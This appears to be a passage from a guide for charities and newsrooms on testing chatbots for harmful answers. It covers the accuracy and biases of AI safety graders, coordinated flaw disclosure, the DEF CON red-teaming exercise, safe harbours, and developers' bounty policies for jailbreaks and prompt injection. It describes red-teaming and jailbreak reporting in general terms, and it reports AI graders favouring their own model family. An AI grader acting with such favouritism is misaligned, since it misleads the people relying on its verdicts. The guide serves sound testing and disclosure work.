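*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the lowest agreement with human judgment. It compares four specialized safety graders with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, many of the graders' scores were close to guessing. Most testers would find better results, because people in this study labelled only answers that another AI grader had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any grader gets right. The graders were also old, and at least one was built on a Llama 2 model. The study is therefore good evidence that graders fail on difficult cases, but it is a poor guide to their accuracy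 over a whole test.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports far better results. On one set of human-labelled answers, the best grader was right 92.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless answers. A grader from the HarmBench project scored 88.3%, compared with between 45% and 58% on some of the answers in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. A grader's published accuracy may therefore not hold for the answers a tester collects.

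AI graders often make one kind of mistake more than the other. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, published all four counts from a blind check of 500 answers. The AI grader caught 183 of 186 unsafe answers but also flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, often because the topic sounded dangerous. The paper concludes that its harm rates are upper bounds, which is fair, but a grader with the same error rate on safe answers would give a harm rate of about 14% to a model that never gave an unsafe answer.

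For subtler harms, human disagreement limits what any check can show. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues combined three AI graders and compared the result with human labels on about 1,000 answers. On the answers that parents had labelled, kappa was 0.55 between the AI panel and the parents, and 0.52 between one parent and another. The panel agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with each other, which is the most one could ask, but neither level of agreement was very high.

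An average can also hide the worst disagreements. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared GPT-4o's ratings of simulated conversations with those of clinicians. Reliability was 0.76 with GPT-4o included, practically the same as among the clinicians alone. But in the most common kind of disagreement, about a fifth of the 232, GPT-4o rated a conversation as having a high potential for harm while a clinician rated it as best practice. Someone should read those conversations before publishing results based on the grader's ratings.

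An AI grader's accuracy also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found AI graders generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit content such as violence. An AI grader may therefore miss unsafe answers when a charity tests for fraud.

### Graders swayed by style or by their own family

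*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) asked 11 AI graders to compare an answer with a copy that differed only by an apology added at the start, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always called the copy with the apology safer. When the two answers came from different models, adding apologies to one model's answers shifted its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and changing the order of the answers shifted it by up to 29. Graders that agreed more with people were not reliably less affected by such changes.

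The graders were models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Both researchers work at Cohere, and one of Cohere's own models was the most resistant, though the paper prints every grader's scores. Testers can run a small version of the experiment themselves by adding an apology to 20 answers that people have judged harmful and counting how many of the grader's verdicts change.

Graders also tend to favour answers from their own model or its relatives. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The models weren't told who wrote each answer, and telling them slightly weakened the effect, so hiding the names doesn't remove the bias.

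*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found the same bias with yes-or-no criteria that a program could check. Some graders were over 50% more likely to pass a failed answer if it was their own. A vote among graders from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT graders also gave higher scores to other models in their family.

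None of these three studies measured verdicts on harmful content, so the size of this favouritism in a safety test is uncertain. If it carries over, a grader from the tested developer would miss some harmful content. The obvious precaution is to use a grader from another company. A test that covers every large developer can't do this with one grader, so it has to measure the grader's errors for each model instead. In *CAREBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 has 70% of the weight on the grading panel, and a Claude model had the lowest failure rate, 2.3%. GPT-5.4, also on the panel, had the highest, 58.0%. Favouritism is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but it could easily determine the order of two models a few points apart.

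### What to report

To claim that a failure happened once, a tester needs a qualified person to read the answer and confirm that it is harmful. The AI grader's accuracy doesn't matter. A report that gives a rate should state:

- the grader's identity, including the exact version of an AI model, and any link to the developer under test
- the full rubric, or a description of it if the text would itself be dangerous
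- the size of the human-checked sample and how the tester drew it
- the four counts, or the sensitivity and specificity
- how many people checked the answers, their relevant qualifications, what they could see and how often they agreed

A comparison needs the four counts for each system. In the charity's report, the grading entry might say:

- Grader: Example Judge 4, version of 1 August 2026, made by a company unconnected with ExampleChat. It graded each answer once.
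- Rubric: an answer is harmful if a fraudster could use it. The full wording is below.
- Human check: 50 of the 100 answers, drawn at random. Two people graded them separately without seeing the grader's verdicts, agreed on 46 and settled the other four by discussion.
- Counts: the grader was right about 10 harmful and 34 harmless answers. It wrongly flagged five and missed one.
- Rate: 30% as graded, about 22% after correction.
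- Assessors: an adviser who has worked with fraud victims for six years, and a press officer with no specialist training. Both are employees of the charity.

### Grading by hand

The charity would have done better to skip the AI grader and have a person grade the answers. At two minutes an answer, one person can read 100 answers in under three and a half hours. Lee and colleagues compared two uses of the same human effort, checking an AI grader and grading test answers directly. If the AI grader is right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless answers, their formula shows that using it gives a more precise result than direct grading only when the true rate of harmful answers is between about 17% and 83%, even with unlimited AI-graded answers. Many of the failures that newspapers care about occur in fewer than 17% of answers.

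A small newsroom can put the answers in a spreadsheet, remove the product names so that reporters can't favour one chatbot over another, and shuffle the rows. Two reporters then answer a few plain questions about each one, such as "Did it refuse?" and "Does it give steps someone could follow?", and an editor settles the differences. For anything technical, an outside expert should read every answer that the reporters call harmful, plus some that they don't. An outsider is also less likely to be hoping for a story, a bias that hiding the product names doesn't remove.

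An AI grader can do the first sort of 1,000 answers. If it flags 60, the reporters can read all 60 and a random 100 of the other 940. Even if they find no harm in those 100, up to about 3% of the 940, or 28 answers, could still be harmful, and the article should say so.

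## Sharing prompts with the developer and coordinated flaw disclosure

So that readers can weigh a denial, a test report should say what the tester sent to the developer, when, and what the developer replied. The charity might write:

- Sent: all 100 prompts and answers, with the start time of each conversation, the grading rule and every verdict.
- Recipients: the developer's address for safety reports, with a copy to its press office.
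- Timing: 19 October 2026, a week after the test and a week before publication.
- Conditions: none. We signed nothing and did not agree to a delay.
- Reply: on 23 October the developer said that it had run the same prompts and that 8% of the answers were harmful. It did not name the version it used or send us the answers.
- Changes: we changed nothing in the report after the reply.

With this material the developer can try to reproduce the result, dispute it or fix the problem. The two answers in the charity's original email were not enough for any of these. Suppose each of the two prompts produces a harmful answer in 30% of trials. A developer that tried each one once would get two harmless answers 49% of the time, and could truthfully say it hadn't reproduced the problem. If it ran 100 such prompts, it would almost certainly get at least 15 harmful answers.

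Full transcripts also let the developer point out grading mistakes. If the charity identifies its account, the developer may be able to find the conversations in its own logs and check that the account sent 100 prompts and not 1,000, which readers can't do.

Like the charity's report, the developer's reply needs to state the version, the date, the number of trials and the grading rule. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the 8% in the entry above means that the charity's grader flagged too many answers, that the developer's grader flagged too few, or that the developer had changed the chatbot since the test.

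### Compared with a request for comment

A journalist's request for comment is mainly meant to let the company respond. It usually goes to the press office with a summary of the findings and a deadline of a day or two, which is enough time to write a statement but not to run a test.

Reporters have reason to share little with a developer before publication, since the company might give the story to a friendlier outlet or ask its lawyers to stop it. To reveal only the story's subject, a newsroom could send the developer's safety staff the prompts and answers a week ahead, without the draft article, and make the usual request for comment later.

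A developer can check 100 answers in a week but may need longer to fix any problems. Whether the tester should also wait for a fix depends on what publication would reveal. The charity's prompts simply asked for help with a fraud, so a fraudster would learn only which chatbot to try. A tester who had found a reliable way around the safeguards would have a much stronger reason to wait, at least before publishing the method.

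### How sharing can go wrong

The developer might make the chatbot refuse the prompts the tester shared without fixing its responses to similar ones. Rerunning the failed prompts won't reveal this, and can make even an unchanged system look better, because the tester picked those prompts for failing the first time.

A tester who wants to check a fix should write two sets of prompts, run both at the same time and share only the first with the developer. If harmful answers later fall from 30 in 100 to 2 in 100 on the shared prompts, but only from 15 in 50 to 14 in 50 on the withheld ones, the fix was too narrow. The published rate should come from the shared set alone, because the developer can't check the other.

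Developers may also ignore a report. In October 2025 the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence that its model would give instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain such silence, since a record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. They offer no direct evidence that this was xAI's reason. Either way, testers should set a publication date themselves instead of waiting for an answer.

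Some developers fix the problem without admitting it. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) acknowledge in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that this occasionally happens with software. If it happens with a chatbot, anyone who tried the prompts after publication would see refusals and might conclude that the tester had invented the results. Dated transcripts are the best protection, and the tester can also ask the developer in writing whether it has changed anything since the test.

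Advance notice also gives the developer time to prepare a rebuttal, which is a disadvantage for the tester but may benefit readers if the rebuttal contains data. The conditions of some reporting channels are a more serious risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that some programmes require a non-disclosure agreement, which could stop the charity from publishing at all, so testers should read the terms before they send anything.

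### Three audiences

ISED divides the recipients of test details into three groups: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and independent overseers, and developers. The table applies ISED's advice to a test like the charity's. The last row is an addition to that advice, for testers who plan to check a fix.

| Material | Public | Trusted body | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, settings, dates and grading rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
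| Prompts that simply ask for harmful help | Yes, or a sample | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful answers | Short, edited extracts | In full | In full |
| Methods of getting round safeguards | A general description | In full | In full |
| Prompts kept for a later check | Their number | In full | Only after the check |

The developer should get everything straight away except the prompts kept for a later check. ISED suggests that impartial bodies, including the government institutes in its international network, should look after test data that developers might otherwise train on. The same bodies could hold these prompts and confirm that the private evidence supports the public claim. ISED does not explain how a charity with no contacts at such an institute would get the material to it.

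Sexual images of children, including those made by an AI model, need separate treatment because possessing or sending them can be a crime whatever the purpose. *FLARE-AI*, the 2026 proposal for handling flaw reports, therefore starts its form with a screening question about such images and directs anyone who answers yes to the appropriate authorities. Testers in this area should get legal advice before they begin.

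### Coordinated disclosure in software

In software security, someone who finds a vulnerability (a weakness that an attacker could exploit) reports it privately to the software's maker. The company confirms the problem and writes a fix, while the finder keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days. The finding then becomes public so that customers know to update. If the vulnerability affects several companies, a coordinator can contact them all, as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done since 1988. A public catalogue gives each vulnerability a number so that people can tell which one a report describes. *FLARE-AI* cites research finding that disclosure by outsiders greatly speeds up companies' fixes.

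AI flaws fit this process badly, partly because people expect AI models to make mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is of little use but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. For some harms a single failure is unacceptable, so whether one failure is worth reporting has to be decided case by case. The usual definition of a vulnerability doesn't help, because it covers only damage to a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a chatbot that writes a scam letter damages none of these.

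One flaw may also affect many developers, since models with similar designs or training data often fail in similar ways. The tester may not know which other models share the flaw.

Finally, some flaws may have no clean fix. Cattell and colleagues say that a developer may have to retrain the model, alter its design or redefine its purpose. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks (ways of getting round safeguards) takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both may be right, because blocking a known technique is easier than teaching a model to tell a fraudster from a bank employee writing a scam warning, and a 90-day deadline suits the first task much better.

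### The 2024 call for a safe harbour

A tester who sends transcripts to a developer may be giving it proof that they broke its rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading developers' terms of service prohibited testing for most sensitive flaws. They knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney the worst offender. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge how common or justified the suspensions were.

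Their proposal, published in March 2024, asks developers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer would not sue over good-faith research that followed its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would restore any that it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would:

- test only the systems that the developer had opened to testing
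- report problems promptly
- avoid harming users, disrupting services or using other people's data
- keep the details of a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for longer if publishing them would break the law

One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people had done, and that anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. This works for lawsuits, where a court can examine the facts afterwards, but less well for account suspensions, because the developer may have to decide within minutes whether fraud prompts come from a charity testing the model or a gang planning to commit fraud.

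Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers in advance, or that an independent reviewer could hear appeals. Vouching would suit academics who use an API but would be awkward for a newsroom testing a consumer app, because a developer that knew which accounts belonged to testers could treat them differently from ordinary customers. An appeal after a suspension avoids this problem.

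A safe harbour binds only the developer that offers it, so it can't protect a tester from criminal charges. It also protects testers less if the developer alone decides who acted in good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's policies allowed at the time. OpenAI widened its safe harbour in response to a draft of the proposal, though the new scope was still somewhat unclear.

The proposed duty to wait 90 days covers the details of a vulnerability, so the charity could publish its harmful-response rate straight away and keep any sensitive prompts private for longer. Holding back the rate for 90 days seems a poor fit for news about a chatbot, because at the pace of OpenAI's recent updates to "chat-latest", the product would change about twice before the report appeared.

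### Measuring flaws against the developer's own documents

A developer that welcomes reports must still decide which ones describe a real flaw. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The developer would state that intent and scope in an expanded model card, a document that describes a model and its limits. For example, the developer might state that an image generator produces pictures that are safe for children.

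Someone who found a flaw would submit at least one prompt and the model's answer, and explain how they contradicted the card. The developer would first check that the examples supported the claim, then decide whether the claim was within scope. It could reject a report whose examples were unrepresentative. The sender could then appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the developer's confidential data before ruling.

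The panel is the best part of the proposal. Often only the developer knows how frequently a model fails across all its users, so without a panel the developer could reject a sound report on statistical grounds that nobody else can check. A panel could also protect a developer from a misleading report without requiring it to publish private data.

Basing the definition on the card is a weakness, because a developer can avoid violations by promising little. Cattell and colleagues call the card for one Mistral model "quite sparse and incomplete" for this purpose. They propose bringing any use that becomes common into scope, even if the developer never listed it, but they leave the threshold for "common" blank. Outside testers can avoid the problem in public reports by stating their own rule for what counts as harmful.

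Cattell and colleagues also want developers to add the reported examples to their training and testing data, and to recheck them as the model changes. Rechecking is sensible because an old flaw can return in a new version. But a model trained on those examples may pass the recheck and still fail on similar requests, so the developer would also need to test it on new examples.

### The DEF CON exercise

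Cattell and colleagues' framework had a large public trial in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes how 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, paired with a safety filter called WildGuard. They prepared 200 reports in two days. Judges considered whether each flaw was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the model's documentation. The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

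The judges sent most reports back at the first check, typically because they contained one example of a known kind of failure and no evidence of a pattern. To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for a systematic one. Participants then mass-produced single jailbreaks, and at the end of the first day the judges stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges first rejected his single examples, and again when they stopped paying for them. But the $50 payments in between kept him going, and he learned to build systematic cases. He won $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid.

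This is good evidence that reporters can learn to show a pattern and that open reporting creates a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. Before the event, Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024) noted that many of the reports that companies received described oddities that would be hard for anyone else to repeat.

McGregor and colleagues recommend screening people by their record of useful reports. That would reduce the workload, but a charity making its first report could end up at the back of the queue because it has no record. Outside testers can help by sending one report that gives the flaw's rate across 100 trials instead of 30 separate complaints. Developers could also use software to group near-identical reports, as security researchers suggested during the design of *FLARE-AI*.

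The judges often had to decide for themselves what counted as harmful. Some answers were harmful only if the user had bad intentions, and others were illegal or offensive in one country and acceptable in another. The documentation didn't always help. One participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false, and its model card could be read as supporting that use. The judges responded by changing the card to exclude legal advice. McGregor and colleagues say this makes harm less likely among responsible users, but it has no effect on people who never read the card.

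The organisers' software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not mislead the judges by submitting only the failures. An outside test has no such neutral log, and the nearest substitute is to send the developer every prompt and answer. From the reports, the judges also discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than expected. A developer that receives full transcripts may similarly find that a fault is in a filter rather than the model.

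The exercise is weaker evidence about how a commercial developer would behave. Participants could argue with the judges in person, and McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed without that contact. Cattell and colleagues had planned for independent experts to settle disputes, but the judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, while volunteers helped participants make their case. The event therefore tested whether people could write useful reports, but not whether an independent appeal would work.

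### The 2025 flaw report

In March 2025, 34 authors from 24 organisations combined these ideas into one plan in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The paper calls for standard flaw reports with rules for researchers, broad disclosure programmes with safe harbours, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Several of its authors had worked on the 2024 proposals or the DEF CON exercise, so the agreement between these projects is not independent support for them.

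Under the rules of engagement in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), researchers should do no harm to users, safeguard privacy and report responsibly. Longpre and Appel, in their summary of the plan, say developers should not take legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke these rules. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is better for a small charity than having to prove its own good faith.

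The flaw report itself would include:

- the system concerned
- the relevant times
- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it
- the policies that the flaw violates
- tags to help the developer decide how urgent it is
- for flaws in a model's answers, statistics on how often relevant prompts produce them

Some of the same researchers later built a new version of the form, *FLARE-AI*, after consulting 49 experts. Researchers wanted a short form and developers wanted a detailed one, so as a compromise only six fields are required: who is reporting, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the flaw's impact and the time. Optional questions, shown only when they apply, bring the total to as many as 30.

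Frequency statistics are an optional field. This is reasonable for a member of the public who has seen one alarming answer, but it also allows many single-example reports like those that overwhelmed the judges at DEF CON. Testers who know how often a flaw occurs should always include the rate.

The form also records a flaw's severity for individuals and for society separately. Academics had pointed out that flattery, for instance, may look harmless in one conversation but do serious damage across a population. Recording both won't settle every dispute over what counts as a flaw, but it lets a developer see why a tester thinks a mild-looking answer matters.

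### One report for several developers

A researcher who finds a flaw in several models currently has to contact each developer separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of form-filling. The reporting tool FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the systems named in the report, and the researcher chooses which of them receive it. When the tool launched in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through it.

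Testers might not want to send their prompts to every developer. If the charity planned to compare ExampleChat with its rivals a month later, sharing the prompts now would give the rivals time to prepare. The charity could finish the comparison before sharing the prompts, or write new prompts for the comparison.

The 2025 plan goes further and proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports to developers, hosting companies, app makers and government agencies, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay before publication and handle requests for more time. This would be a clear improvement on letting the developer decide alone, though the centre would need enough independence to refuse an extension to a large developer.

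A collection of unfixed flaws would be valuable to criminals, and each extra recipient could leak it. *FLARE-AI* reduces this risk by keeping no central copy of the reports. A coordination centre could not fully copy this approach, because it would need records to track fixes and enforce deadlines. But flaws already become public without a centre. According to Stanford HAI, people currently either email flaws to developers and hear nothing more, or post them on social media, where criminals can read them too.

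Barton-Cooper and Gleave have since proposed a similar clearinghouse that would also grade jailbreaks by a common standard and publish how long each developer took to fix them. Developers would help write the standard and pay for the rewards, so the clearinghouse would need rules to stop them from influencing its decisions.

In June 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026). A replacement text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), defines a flaw in almost the same words as *FLARE-AI*. It would direct NIST to support voluntary reporting, set up a national database of flaws or adapt an existing one, and develop norms for when to make flaws public. It includes no safe harbour.

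### The flaw report beside the public report

A flaw report is for the people who have to fix a problem, while a public test report is for people deciding whether to believe a claim. The table compares the fields of *FLARE-AI* with the items a public report needs.

| Subject | Flaw report | Public test report |
|---|---|---|
| System | Product and model version | Version, access surface, system prompt and tools |
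| Time | Required | Date, hours and time zone |
| Prompts and answers | Steps to reproduce the flaw, with evidence files | Full text, or a description if the text is dangerous |
| Frequency | Optional statistics | Trials, settings, discarded runs and margin of error |
| Grading | No separate field | Rule, grader and human check |
| Severity | For individuals and for society | Often missing |
| Policy violated | Optional | Often missing |
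| Other systems affected | Yes | Only those tested |
| Contact with the developer | Plans for publication | What the developer received, when, and its reply |
| Conflicts of interest | No separate field for commercial or campaigning interests | Yes |

The flaw report's biggest gap is that it has no field for how outputs were graded. A developer that received the charity's figure of 30% through this form would learn that an AI grader had produced it only if the charity mentioned this in the description. The form is also imprecise about how the user reached the model. Developers told its designers that they need this information, yet the published example groups ChatGPT, the API and OpenAI's testing site together as one system.

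Public reports could borrow the fields for policy and severity. If the charity quoted the developer's own rule against helping with fraud, the developer could not easily claim that the answers were acceptable. The severity field would help readers distinguish a clumsy scam letter from one that could empty a bank account.

To avoid doing the work twice, the charity could fill in the short version of the flaw report and send it to the developer with its full test report and transcripts. The public report would then need only the date of the flaw report and the names of the organisations that received it.

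## Whether AI developers accept outside flaw reports

If one of the large American developers had made ExampleChat, the charity would probably have somewhere to send its flaw report. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI all invite outsiders to report harmful answers. But their promises about reply times, payment and legal protection mostly apply to security flaws, so they usually wouldn't cover the charity's report on scam letters.

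### What the policies cover

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, came to chatbots from the software industry. When OpenAI opened one in 2023, it ruled the content of model answers "strictly out of scope", saying that safety issues were not "individual, discrete bugs", TechTarget reported. In August 2024, Axios reported in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* that no technology company yet had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot answers.

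OpenAI (2026) has since offered to pay for some of them through a public Safety Bug Bounty, which opened on 25 March 2026. The bounty mainly covers harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's own information and ways of evading account restrictions. Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. The charity could argue that scam letters harm people directly, but "make the model refuse more often" may not be specific enough to count as a fix.

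Under the bounty's rules, an attack that uses third-party text to hijack a user's agent must work at least 50% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many times a reporter should test the attack, and a small number of attempts could mislead both the reporter and OpenAI. For example, an attack with a true success rate of 60% has about a one in six chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten attempts.

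Anthropic excludes jailbreaks and harmful content from the bounty policy it published on the platform HackerOne in May 2026, but gives an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. The list of reporting channels that Anthropic updated in July gives a different address for the same kind of report, so a careful tester would write to both.

Google tells people to report harmful answers through the feedback tool inside each product. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that the tool records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem. This is a good reason to use the tool, since testers often can't see the model version. But feedback on single answers is poorly suited to reporting a rate, such as 30 harmful answers out of 100. Google's other reason, quoted in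 SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, is that a reward programme isn't "the right format" for content issues.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* doesn't normally pay for content issues, but testers can file them in the same portal as security flaws, under the label "AI derived harm". Microsoft also asks for the conversation ID, which the chatbot displays on request. Other developers could usefully do the same, because staff can use the ID to find the exact conversation.

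In a policy file with a listed expiry date of June 2026, xAI gives one email address for model safety issues and another for security flaws, and pays only for reports of security flaws. For Meta and two Chinese developers, the table relies on the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), a July 2025 comparison. The comparison covers only bounties, so a company marked "none" in those rows may still have a reporting address.

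A dash means that the dated document doesn't address the point.

| Developer | Date of policy | Harmful answers | Bounty | Safe harbour | Response time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nov 2025 (security), Mar 2026 (safety), Jul 2026 (biology) | Jailbreaks excluded, other harms case by case | Yes, up to $50,000 in a private biology programme | Widened in 2024, scope unclear | Aims for 3 business days (security) | Silence during a fix (security); non-disclosure agreement (biology) |
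| Anthropic | May 2026 | Excluded, but accepted by email | Security flaws, with separate programmes for its filters | Legal only | 3 business days | After written confirmation |
| Google | Oct 2025 | Excluded, but accepted through product feedback | Security and abuse, up to $20,000 | – | – | – |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Oct and Nov 2026 | Normally unpaid, but accepted through the portal | Security flaws, $100 to $30,000 | Legal, with a limited waiver of site rules | Review typically takes 2 weeks | Silence until fixed, and 30 days more for attack details |
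| xAI | Expired Jun 2026 | Unpaid, but accepted by email | Security flaws, $250 to $20,000 | – | – | – |
| Meta | Jul 2025 | – | Privacy and security flaws | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek, Zhipu AI | Jul 2025 | – | None for model flaws | – | – | – |

### Payment and silence

OpenAI's biology programme is the clearest example of a developer paying outside testers who agree to secrecy. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the top reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats its entire biosafety challenge. Everyone accepted into the programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy makes sense for a method that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it also means that the public may never learn how many people succeeded. This makes the programme unsuitable for an outside tester who wants to publish a failure rate.

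Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated in November 2026, require submissions to stay confidential until Microsoft has fixed the problem. Researchers can't include them in conference papers before then, and anyone who imposes a deadline for the fix loses the bounty. The terms apply to anyone who submits a vulnerability, and they don't clearly exempt an unpaid report of harmful answers. A newsroom should settle this with Microsoft in writing before it uses the portal. People can opt out of the bounty programme by email, but Microsoft doesn't say whether that lifts the confidentiality requirement.

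Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until it gives written permission. It sets no deadline for giving that permission. Since the policy puts harmful answers out of scope, the charity could reasonably conclude that this rule doesn't cover its test. But then the test would probably also fall outside the safe harbour, which protects research done under the policy.

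The safe harbour also gives journalists less certain protection. Anthropic generally presumes good faith if people test for the "sole purpose" of finding a vulnerability and reporting it to the company, and meet other conditions. A newsroom that tests a chatbot to write about it has a second purpose, so Anthropic alone would decide whether to treat it as acting in good faith.

Under its milder security policy, OpenAI (2025) asks people not to disclose a flaw while it works on a fix, and says it will then agree a disclosure timeline with them. The policy doesn't cover jailbreaks or other model behaviour, for which it refers readers to unnamed "dedicated channels".

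### Evidence on how developers treat reports

In the broadest study, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for a public way to report a flaw at 264 companies taken from market lists of AI products. They found none at 36% of the companies. The figure was 8% for companies that make models and 68% for those selling data science platforms.

Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Acceptance depended heavily on the kind of flaw:

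- model extraction (copying a model through its answers): 90%
- prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that the model reads): 71%
- harmful or unsafe outputs: 45%
- jailbreaks: 27%
- hallucinations (invented facts): 17%

These percentages are rough because they are based on so few policies, but their order is consistent with the large developers' own pages. Companies are more willing to accept flaws that resemble ordinary security bugs. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 recorded incidents involving these companies, and most of the incidents were about content. The incidents come from a database that relies on journalists, users and researchers, who are more likely to notice an offensive answer than a quiet data theft, so the true mismatch between policies and incidents may be smaller.

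Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the company policies that mentioned AI, against 18% of those that didn't. This may be because the companies with the most developed reporting programmes were also the first to add AI to them. The study predates OpenAI's safety bounty, so some of its counts are probably out of date.

A policy doesn't show what happens after someone sends a report, and there is little public evidence of it. Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports by October 2025, so it accepts some, but the total doesn't show how many were about harmful answers. None of the policies in the table gives the share of reports about harmful answers that led to a fix.

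Outside flaw reports have had mixed results. At DEF CON in 2024, judges accepted evidence that OLMo gave legal advice, and they changed its model card, though a commercial developer might be less receptive. Rich Barton-Cooper's report to xAI about chemical weapons instructions got only an automated reply. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier academic case in which researchers reported one weakness to several providers of commercial language models. The researchers received little response, and most of the providers had not fixed the weakness at that time.

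### HackerOne's safe-harbour terms

Developers can adopt a standard promise to protect testers instead of writing their own. HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for companies including Anthropic and xAI, launched one for AI research in January, called the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it agrees to exempt good-faith AI research, on a limited basis, from terms of service that would get in the way. The company also agrees not to sue researchers or report them for that research. If someone else sues a researcher, the company will make known on request that the research was in good faith.

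The definition of good-faith research covers testing for an "unintended outcome" as well as a vulnerability, so it could include the charity's fraud prompts. The information must be used mainly to make the system or its users safer, and a newspaper article warning users arguably does that. The charity would have to report its findings to the company, because the promise covers only research reported while the programme is active. The promise also covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so if ExampleChat ran on another developer's model, that developer could still object.

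Anthropic and Microsoft each reserve the right to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne says a company should not decide this alone, and that the two sides should look to common standards if they disagree. But this view appears in HackerOne's explanatory guide, not in the promise that companies adopt, so it may not bind anyone.

Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, whereas its older safe harbour for conventional security research is on by default in new programmes. In the published record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy, the field for the AI safe harbour is empty. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic declined it, because the field for the older one is also empty even though the policy contains Anthropic's own safe harbour.

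A developer could adopt HackerOne's AI safe-harbour promise and display its badge, yet still exclude reports of harmful answers from its programme. HackerOne's platform doesn't require this exclusion, since its *AI Bug Bounty* describes programmes that cover safety as well as security. HackerOne has a commercial interest in developers adopting the promise, because clearer legal terms bring researchers to the programmes it sells.

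### Coordination and public databases

The Disclosure Coordination Center proposed in 2025 doesn't appear to exist, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for a similar clearinghouse in 2026. The nearest working substitute is the FLARE-AI tool, which doesn't set publication dates or follow up on fixes.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, share information about risks with each other. According to Anthropic, the Forum announced plans in 2026 to extend this sharing to a broader range of third parties. That could spread news of a flaw that affects several models. The scheme would be a weaker check than an independent centre, because it would be run by the companies being tested.

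The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (CVE) is of little use for outside tests of chatbots. OpenAI can assign CVE numbers for its own products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour. It generally doesn't assign them to faults on its servers either, so even a security flaw in ChatGPT might never get an entry.

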